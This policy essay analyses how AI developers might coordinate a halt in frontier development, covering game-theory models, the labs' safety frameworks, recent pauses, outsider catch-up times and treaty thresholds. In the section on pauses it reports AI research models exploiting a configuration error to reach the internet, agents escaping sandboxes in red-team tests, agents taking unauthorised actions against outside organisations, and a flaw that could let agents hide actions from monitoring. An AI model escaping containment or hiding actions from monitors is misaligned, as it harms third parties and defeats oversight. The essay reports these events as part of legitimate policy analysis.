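In the left-hand column, a developer does best by matching its rival's choice, which makes the game a stag hunt. In the right-hand column, it does best to continue whatever the rival does, even though both would prefer a joint halt to a race. The danger is the same in both columns, which differ only in how much the developers value winning.

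Suppose a developer puts the danger at only 5% if it goes on alone and 3% after a joint halt. It will go on if it values winning more than about 1.02 times as much as sharing (0.97/0.95), as nearly any company would. But a greedier developer that accepts Carlsmith's risk figures and values winning 1.7 times as much as sharing will stop. Differing beliefs about risk can therefore matter more than greed, and anyone who designs an agreement around penalties and payments alone may be working on the wrong problem.

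The developer that doubts the danger may not even want an enforceable agreement. If it thinks the risk is 5% whoever wins the race, then on the left-hand column's values a joint halt is worth 0.97 to it, winning the race 1.425 and losing it 0.475. It will refuse to sign if it rates its chance of winning above about 52%. A developer that accepts Carlsmith's risks would sign even if it were certain to win, because winning is worth only 0.75 to it. Carlsmith acknowledges that an actor who doesn't believe in the danger may rush regardless of what the others do and not want everyone to slow down, in which case neither game describes the situation.

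The condition also depends on how far a halt would lower the risk. A pessimist who puts the risk at 50% without a halt and 45% after one will carry on if winning is worth more than 1.1 times as much as sharing. A developer who thinks a halt would achieve little therefore makes the same decision as one who thinks none is necessary. Advocates have to persuade a developer both that its next model is dangerous and that people would use the extra time well. Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter was that people wouldn't have used the time well.

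People inside one company can disagree widely about how dangerous AI is and whether the company can build it safely. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, as Axios reported, and said the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei writes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". But thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects he would notice if it could not. Whether Anthropic would carry on therefore depends partly on whose estimate the company uses.

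Carlsmith argues from the stag hunt that predictions about a rival can be self-fulfilling. A developer that announces that its rivals will never stop gives them a reason to continue. This warning is fair, but it applies only where both sides already fear the outcome of carrying on enough to prefer a joint halt.

### When one mistake is enough

Even if each developer acts sensibly on its own estimate of the risk, that estimate can be wrong, and a step that any developer can take alone will go ahead if just one of them is too optimistic. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine several people who all want the best for everyone. Each can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery, and each may misjudge its value. If they all act on their own judgment,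 the most optimistic person decides for the group, so the group takes harmful steps more often than it would if only one member could decide.

Even if no developer is greedy, one may carry on by mistake. Suppose the next increment is dangerous, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. If the five each make a fresh, independent judgment three times during a long halt, the chance that at least one goes ahead at some point is 79%.

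Equal error rates are a simplification, and one careless developer can account for most of the danger. If four developers each have a 2% chance of error and the fifth has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 35%. Even if the four careful developers never made an error, it would still be 30%.

The assumption that developers judge independently matters even more. Frontier developers read the same research, test their models in similar ways and hire one another's staff, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five always reached the same verdict, the chance of a wrong step would fall back to 10%. If they did so half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 25%. A mutual auditor of the kind Alaga and Schuett propose would push the developers towards a single verdict, which would lower the chance of a wrong step. But when that verdict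 was mistaken, all five would go ahead, and no developer would disagree and prompt the others to check again.

A developer can protect itself to some extent by treating the others' restraint as evidence. Suppose each developer correctly judges 90% of safe steps and 90% of dangerous ones, and a proposed step is equally likely to be safe or dangerous before anyone assesses it. If one developer judges the step safe and four others independently judge it dangerous, the chance that it is safe is about 1 in 730. The first developer should then distrust its own analysis. It will probably reply that it knows something the others don't, such as a safety technique it has kept secret, or that they are calling the step dangerous because they have fallen behind. Either reply may be true. In the first case, at least, the developer can show the others the technique before going ahead.

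A veto has the opposite fault, because it blocks too many safe steps. If each of the five has a 10% chance of misjudging any step, safe or dangerous, and any one of them can block it, then 41% of safe steps get blocked. With a majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision is under 1% in either direction, provided the five judge independently. A veto could still be right for the worst dangers. If safe and dangerous steps are equally common, it beats a majority vote when a wrong go-ahead is more than about 47 times as bad as a needless delay. Human extinction is surely that much worse, but a somewhat higher rate of cybercrime might not be. These figures also assume that the five judge honestly, and a developer with a veto over its competitors' products has an obvious reason to find them dangerous.

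### How competition reduces caution

Developers also decide how careful to be while they carry on. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a team is indifferent between a disaster and a rival's safe victory.

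Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team gives up a little safety, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ for each unit it gives up, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. In return it runs a higher risk in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

$$s=\frac{\mu}{ne}$$

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean less caution.

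When all capabilities are public, only the leader and the runner-up matter. Let Δ be the capability gap between them and s the leader's safety level. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. It gains by doing so if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which is what it gets by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With μ set at 1, the average risks of disaster are as follows.

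| Teams | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised by the effect of knowing rivals' progress in their model of an AI race. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little on average by cutting corners on safety, but a leader who sees a close second behind it has to cut them or lose. This counts against the hope that openness between laboratories will calm the race. The capability scores that Kaplan published in December put the best models on sale from OpenAI and Anthropic three points apart, the sort of near tie that pushes a leader to cut corners in the race model.

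I would not want to overstate this, though, because the model leaves out most of what a halt consists of.

The model has a single race with a single winner, and the teams can neither make agreements nor check one another's precautions. The information they receive is about capability. An evaluator's report that a rival has stopped, or that its safeguards are good, is a different kind of information, and nothing in the model gives reason to think it would make anyone less careful.

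The model gives a precise version of what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, in which a developer that is ahead uses its lead for safety. The size of the lead limits how cautious the developer can be, and nobody has much of a lead in a hard race. Carlsmith's other form of restraint by a single developer is dropping out of the race, which means stopping even if it falls behind. A developer that drops out can still do safety research and share it, but those who remain pose the same danger as before.

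### What the laboratories promise to do if rivals proceed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a policy for handling the most serious risks from their models. All three companies now take their rivals' actions into account in these frameworks.

Anthropic changed its position most. In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment lasted through version 2.2, which Anthropic replaced on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Kaplan explained to Time magazine that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Semafor's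 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes recommendations for the whole industry, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The latest version found in public is 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026. An appendix covers three situations, the first two of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

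- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay its own work until it does.
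- If one competitor adopts a markedly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

If even one careless rival is close behind, neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are careful. A halt would also be most useful in this situation. In April 2026, the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but it didn't promise to pause.

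Anthropic argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Carlsmith's comparison of 50% with 60% follows the same reasoning, that a developer should carry on if its rivals would do worse. The argument holds only if Anthropic really is the more careful developer, and every laboratory can believe that about itself. Amodei adds that a leading company can start what he calls a race to the top, in which competitors copy its good practices to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a company that is behind can still have this influence, though less of it. This weakens the case for needing to lead. thezvi objects that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence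 as well as towards better safety.

OpenAI added its clause on 15 April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The clause says that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* attaches four conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective. The original framework of December 2023 had no clause on rivals and barred further development of any model whose risk remained critical after safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the new clause drew criticism. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's reasoning in one respect, because it applies only when a rival has released a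 dangerous system, not while the rival is still developing one. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework by August because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds.

Google makes no promise about what it will do if rivals proceed. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) states that Google's precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google may count the extra risk from releasing a model as low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It may also accept its security as adequate if it matches what others use for similar models. The first version, from May 2024, provided for pausing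 development or deployment, or adding further protocols, if a model approached a dangerous level before the protections were ready. The February 2025 version stated that Google's adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. The equivalent passage in version 3.1 omits that sentence, but the comparison with rivals remains. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

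Measuring risk against competitors looks reasonable for one company but works badly when many do it. If a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere, one more model with weak safeguards adds little risk. Once a second developer has released such a model for that reason, the third has an even better excuse. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warned of this collective weakening after scoring 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest with 34%, under a policy it has since replaced. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision.

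Developers may find such vagueness more attractive as laws start to penalize broken commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. That sum is trivial for these companies, but the risk of a fine still gives them some reason to promise less.

### Pauses that single laboratories have taken

By their own account, these companies can't be expected to stop while others continue, although two of them have done so for short periods.

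After the July breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), posted on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in RL training on the latest models intended for release. The company's largest planned RL run was still on hold. By then it also had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack skills, and much of the work on Astra had to wait for stricter security. OpenAI admitted to "great cost and delays", and its new monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had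 paused parts of its development over safety.

In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. RL training and internal use resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before restarting. OpenAI later said it had chosen to pause even though this set it back against competitors and it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

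That is a counterexample to the claim that competition makes any solitary pause impossible, but it is weaker evidence about whether a developer would give up the next capability increment. OpenAI had an urgent reason of its own to stop, since its models were breaking into other people's systems, and it has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The liability and embarrassment from another breach would fall on OpenAI, whereas the risk of extinction falls on everyone. A company can act quickly on the first kind of risk and still rely on its rivals to reduce the second. Eleven days is also a small part of a model's development, and OpenAI intended from the start to resume.

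Outsiders could confirm only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so a rival relying on the announcement would have learned of it late. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

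Anthropic had also paused some cyber tests and high-risk training environments in August, after its models took unauthorised actions, and later resumed most of the training, according to Report's *Axios* (2026), an Azerbaijani summary of Axios's reporting. In its best-known act of restraint, it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as Tech Trenches quotes him. But Anthropic delayed a release, and nothing in the account shows that its internal research slowed down, so this may not be a real example of a developer giving up its lead. Outsiders also have only Amodei's estimate of how large the lead was and how much of it Anthropic gave up.

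Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run from November to January comes closer to a test. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. UA.News reports that more than 100 further employees are moving to safety and security work, that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, and that it has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If this is accurate, the company has committed staff and money to safety and security as well as delaying the run.

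Tech Trenches asks how anybody outside Anthropic could verify the delay. Nobody outside saw the original November date, nobody will see the run begin, and Anthropic alone decides when the security work is good enough. The same doubt applies to its 14-day waiting period, since Amodei's essay mentions no published log of which jobs used the new model. The one piece of evidence in the company's favour is its prospectus, filed on 26 October, which states that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. A false statement there carries legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that some part of the schedule moved. It also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

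OpenAI, too, says that it has slowed releases as well as training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But a developer can hold back one version and sell the next, so an outsider would need to know what work continued inside the company to judge how much it gave up by waiting.

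Anthropic will face a harder decision in January. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by then. Postponing again would add to the time already lost, and Anthropic would be doing so without a promise from any rival to wait.

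## Working out whose agreement is enough

If Anthropic postpones its training run again in January and no rival joins it, the frontier will stand still only until OpenAI catches up, which would probably take about six weeks. OpenAI's best model on sale was three points behind Anthropic's on the scores that Kaplan published, and Epoch AI found that a gap of eight points on a closely related index corresponded to about four months in 2026.

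Coordination power is an actor's ability to prevent the next capability increment, by abstaining from development or by making others abstain. A coalition is sufficient if its members' joint abstention would delay that increment for as long as wanted, whatever outsiders do. Both depend on what the actors can prevent, so more signatures may add nothing. In September 2026, 20 countries including Canada, Germany and South Africa urged UN members to explore an international institution that would set standards and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. On the same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Most frontier developers are American, so that refusal probably matters more to a halt than the 20 signatures do.

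### How long outsiders need to catch up

Suppose every member of a coalition freezes its best model. An outsider is g months behind, meaning that it has just reached the level the members reached g months ago, and it works at s times the speed the members had before they stopped. It draws level after t months, where

$$t=\frac{g}{s}$$

An outsider that is three months behind and works at half the speed the members had before the halt needs six months to catch up. If there are several outsiders, the coalition stays ahead only until the first one catches up. Recruiting a developer that is a year behind therefore doesn't extend the lead while one that is three months behind stays out.

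Most published estimates of g compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. For each major open-weight model, Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, looks up when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when it was released. Moonshot was presumably working on its next model in the meantime, so the increase overstates how much further behind the company fell.

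Other measures give larger gaps. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure may better reflect what outsiders can do.

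There is less evidence about s. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimates, which are based on how long a task models can complete. Open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, but the length of task they could complete doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. Dividing 5.5 by 3.9 gives an s of about 1.4. This is probably somewhat high, because Mozilla promotes open models and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy.

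The table shows how many months an outsider needs to catch up. The last row is an assumption, included for readers who think the nearest serious rival is a full year behind.

| Gap | Months behind | At half speed | At equal speed | At 1.4 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Mozilla, length of task | 4.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6.5 | 13 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
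| Private benchmarks | 9 | 18 | 9 | 6.4 |
| Assumed | 12 | 24 | 12 | 8.6 |

Amodei hopes that pacing will add a year or two. To keep an outsider that is now three months behind from catching up for a year, a coalition that has halted would have to slow the outsider to a quarter of the coalition's own speed before the halt. A two-year delay would require slowing it to an eighth. If the coalition can't slow the outsider that much, it needs the outsider to join.

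A halt is meant to delay the next increment, though, and an outsider that has drawn level still has to build it. Say the members would have needed w months for that step. The outsider finishes after (g + w)/s months, so

$$\text{delay}=\frac{g+w}{s}-w$$

At equal speed, the delay is g. If g and w are both three months, the delay is nine months for an outsider working at half speed and only 1.3 months for one working at 1.4 times the speed.

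The last figure is too pessimistic if outsiders have been copying. In July 2026, within a week of the release of Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models (training their own models on the American models' answers), according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. A developer can copy only what somebody else has already built. Suppose Moonshot advances at 1.4 times the leaders' speed while it has their models to learn from, and at half their speed when it doesn't. It would catch up in 2.1 months but need another six months for the next step, so the delay would be 5.1 months instead of 1.3. A coalition can't tell in advance which delay it will get, because nobody has seen the followers work without a leader ahead of them.

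The leaders' unreleased models also change the answer. Raschka counts only closed models that are publicly available. Anthropic's internal model from November scored 6.9 points above its best public one on the company's own index. At Epoch's rate of two points a month, that is about three and a half months of progress, which would more than double a three-month gap. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, which would shrink the gap again. If somebody steals the internal model's weights, the thief's gap immediately falls to zero, so part of a coalition's lead depends on its members' security.

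Outsiders can estimate very little of this themselves. Chatham House (2026) points out that private companies control most of the data on what AI can do and how it fails. A government deciding whether a coalition is large enough therefore has to rely on figures from the companies that would have to stop development.

### What each actor can stop

A leading laboratory can stop its own work at any time, but it has no authority over the others. If all the closed American laboratories stopped together, their closest remaining competitor would be Moonshot, which would catch up in about three months if it advanced as fast as they had. They could gain somewhat more time by also holding back new releases.

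While the leading developers are still working, a follower can't delay the next advance at all by stopping. Once the leaders have stopped, the follower's decision about whether to stop too determines how long the halt lasts. The leaders therefore have a reason to recruit followers before stopping, including companies that nobody would invite to a meeting about slowing down today.

Unlike followers that keep their models closed, developers of downloadable models also move other people forward, because anyone with enough chips can start from the published weights. Each release therefore limits how far behind the rest of the world can be. Few people have enough chips, though. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for running it uses at least 64 specialised chips. A publisher could help a halt without fully joining it by continuing to train but keeping the weights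 private. It would still be three months behind the leaders, but it would no longer bring everyone else up to the same point.

Many companies would resist even that. When the White House hinted at banning Chinese models, Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicised a letter against restricting open models. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed it, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither a promise to stop publishing nor a halt at the frontier would remove the abilities of models that are already out. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update.

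Chip makers can affect s, the speed of developers outside the agreement. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier training, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML of the Netherlands builds the machines TSMC relies on. Any of the three could slow outsiders without their consent by no longer supplying them. If one outsider is three months behind and the next is six months behind, halving the first one's speed gains as much time before anyone catches up as recruiting it would. Carlsmith regards this narrow supply chain as a significant source of leverage over AI development.

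The leverage has limits. Chips already in data centres would keep running. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, attributes progress to better chips, larger and longer training runs, and better algorithms, and chip makers don't control the algorithms. China also has its own supplier, Huawei. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that the developer Zhipu trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion adjustable numbers, entirely on Huawei chips. This shows that a foreign embargo would slow Chinese developers without stopping them, though one model doesn't show that Huawei could equip the whole Chinese industry.

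Cloud providers can act faster than chip makers, since they can cut off a customer who trains on rented machines, but they can do nothing about a developer that owns its data centres. The largest providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build models, so their customers would suspect them of using a halt to get rid of competitors.

The American and Chinese governments can each stop every developer on their own territory if they are willing to pass and enforce the laws. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than about coordination between countries, because states already exist to solve problems that companies can't solve among themselves, while no such authority exists between countries. If only the American government acted, Moonshot would catch up with the American developers in about three months. A halt in China alone would delay nothing, because American developers would build the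 next increment anyway.

The United States and China could buy far more time by halting together than the sum of what each could buy alone. If the nearest developer in any third country is 12 months behind, a joint halt buys 12 months, assuming equal speed, which is nine more than an American halt alone. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing such a result by averaging what each party adds over every order in which they could join. The United States adds three months if it joins first and 12 if it joins second, an average of 7.5. China adds nothing if it joins first and nine months if it joins second, an average of 4.5. By this measure, China accounts for more than a third of the time a joint halt buys, even though it would buy none by halting alone.

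Investors can stop a company by refusing to fund its next data centres or by replacing its leaders. *an easy coordination problem* describes Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as holding "borrowed power", which they may keep only while their companies' AI continues to advance. A chief executive's agreement to a halt may therefore be less reliable than it looks, because the owners could overrule a long one. Musk owns more of his company and can act more freely, at least in the short run.

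Investors also have more influence over some companies than others. OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep growing to justify valuations that @IT put at nearly a trillion dollars. Google and Meta can fund their models from advertising, and China supports Moonshot, DeepSeek and others, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Even if all investors wanted a halt, they could end up stopping only the companies most inclined to agree to one, while the rest continued. Employees and scientific bodies also have some power, but they too need to influence more than one company.

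### The smallest group that gains by stopping

A coalition may be able to delay the next increment and still lose more than it gains from the delay. The economist Thomas Schelling studied the general form of this problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). He imagined a crowd in which everyone would rather do something, such as play hockey without a helmet, although all would be better off if nobody did, and looked for k, the smallest number of people who gain by abstaining together even if everyone else carries on. Abstaining is a sacrifice for any smaller group, but a group of k or more gains from it, even if its members resent the people who benefit without contributing.

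For AI developers, k depends on who is in the group. In an example with six developers, A to F are 0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and 12 months behind the frontier and all work at the same speed. Each month of delay is worth 1 to every developer, and each member of the group gives up 4.5 by stopping.

| Who stops | Nearest outsider | Months of delay | Net gain to each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1 | −3.5 |
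| A, B | C | 3 | −1.5 |
| A, B, C | D | 4 | −0.5 |
| A, B, C, D | E | 9 | 4.5 |
| A, B, C, D, E | F | 12 | 7.5 |

Schelling's number is four, but only if the four are A, B, C and D. If B, C, D and E stop instead, A carries on, so there is no delay and each of the four that stopped loses 4.5. The third row is the most worrying. Three leading developers could agree to halt, keep their word and hold the frontier still for four months, then conclude that halts don't work, even though one more member would have more than doubled the delay.

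D has no reason to leave the group of four in this example. If it left, the other three would lose by continuing to abstain and would presumably go back to work, so D would give up its 4.5 and gain nothing. Even if they kept waiting, D would get only four months of delay without abstaining itself, which is less than it has now. E has no reason to join, because it already gets nine months of delay without abstaining and would net only 7.5 as a member. But the example leaves out the value of being alone at the frontier. If the others kept waiting, D would leave if that value were just over half a month of delay. A would leave only if it were more than 4.5, because its departure would end the delay altogether.

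*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), by the economist Scott Barrett, examines when an agreement can survive without anyone to enforce it. No member can gain by leaving such an agreement, and no outsider can gain by joining. He found that it attracts many members only when cooperating would achieve little more than the countries would achieve separately.

In a simple model, each of 20 identical countries loses 3.5 by abstaining, and each abstention benefits all 20 countries by 1. The smallest group whose members gain from abstaining together has four countries, and each gains 0.5. If one left, the other three would stop abstaining, so nobody leaves. In a group of five, each member gains 1.5, but it could leave and gain 4 because the other four would continue to abstain. The agreement therefore shrinks to four members, and the 20 countries together gain 66 instead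 of the 330 they would gain if all of them abstained. If each country instead loses 18.5 by abstaining, the smallest group whose members gain has 19 countries. Almost everyone joins, and the total gain is 28.5 out of a possible 30.

This counts against any plan for a halt that relies on goodwill and a long list of countries. Frontier AI differs from pollution, though, because the members of an agreement aren't interchangeable. A pollution treaty that loses one of its 20 countries loses a twentieth of its effect, but a halt that loses a leading AI developer loses all of it. The developer knows this, so it can't count on the others to stay halted while it resumes work. A small group of indispensable developers should therefore be more stable than Barrett's result suggests. This advantage disappears if a member can leave in secret, because the others won't know to stop waiting.

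### Unanimity, majority and weighted thresholds

The founders of a coalition also have to decide how many members must join before the agreement binds anyone. Under unanimity, nobody stops until every party on a list has signed. A majority rule binds the signatories once more than half of the listed parties have joined, and a weighted threshold gives members different weights based on size or importance. States have tried versions of these rules in treaties.

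The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can enter into force only after 44 named states have ratified it, all of which took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has never entered into force. At the end of 2023 it still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification that year. Requiring many states to ratify makes this kind of failure likely even when most of them are willing. If each of 44 states has an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them do is about 10%, compared with 77% for five states.

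The treaty still seems to have done some good. From 1999 to 2023 only North Korea carried out nuclear test explosions, so most states behaved as if the ban were in force. They had less to lose by waiting than an AI company would, since the main nuclear powers had already tested their weapons many times.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set a weighted threshold for taking effect. It needed 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986, and it entered into force on schedule at the start of 1989. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions, and in 2001 it refused to ratify.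 That left 64%, including Russia's 17%, so the treaty could not reach 55% without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union backed its bid to join the World Trade Organization, and the treaty entered into force the following year.

Kyoto's threshold was met, but world emissions kept rising. It counted only the emissions of industrialised countries, while much of the growth came from countries such as China, which had no targets. A threshold for an AI halt that counted only American developers, or only companies that publish safety frameworks, could likewise be met while other developers continued frontier work.

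Any weighted threshold for AI has a further problem, because the frontier depends on whichever developer is furthest ahead. Damage to the ozone layer, by contrast, depends on the total amount released, so countries that account for two-thirds of consumption can prevent a large part of it. If members with 90% of the world's computing power stopped, and an outsider with 5% was three months behind and kept up its speed, the halt would delay the frontier by only three months. A simple majority of developers would be a worse threshold, since it could consist entirely of developers behind the leader.

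Requiring every developer on a short list to agree fits the problem best, provided that the list names those who would otherwise catch up too soon. This gives each of them a veto, which they could use to demand something in return, as Russia did. The list would also go out of date much faster than a list of states with reactors. One written in 2023 would probably not have included Moonshot, which was founded that year. The parties could instead agree that the halt begins once every developer that could catch up within, say, 12 months has joined, with an independent body redrawing the list every few months. That body would need access to unreleased models in several countries, including some whose governments have not agreed to anything.

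### What the Paris Call could prevent

The widest agreement of 2026 between governments and developers is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups as signatories, and the list was still open. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), unlike the Canadian version, mentions verification among the areas that need urgent results.

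Developers that signed the Paris Call committed to mechanisms for shutting down any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff, but no signatory promised to halt. The developers would then at least be able to stop. But Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, so nothing in the agreement determines when they would have to use the mechanisms. The agreement also isn't binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to its contents but told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that without regulators to follow up "it will never work".

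Suppose the signatories did agree to a halt. Anthropic and OpenAI have the strongest models among them, and Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere also signed. Google and Meta did not, and neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese developer appears on the published lists. If Google were two months behind and kept up its speed, the halt would delay frontier development by two months. If Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also joined, the delay would be about three months, after which Moonshot would catch up. Adding every other company in Europe and Canada would not change either figure.

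The governments look stronger than the companies, at least in theory. ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, is Dutch, Japan supplies much of the world's other chipmaking equipment, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If the Dutch and Japanese governments stopped exporting that equipment, they would slow the growth of computing power everywhere, including in countries that had refused to sign. Existing factories would keep producing, so the effect would take years to build up, and a halt of a few months would end before it became noticeable.

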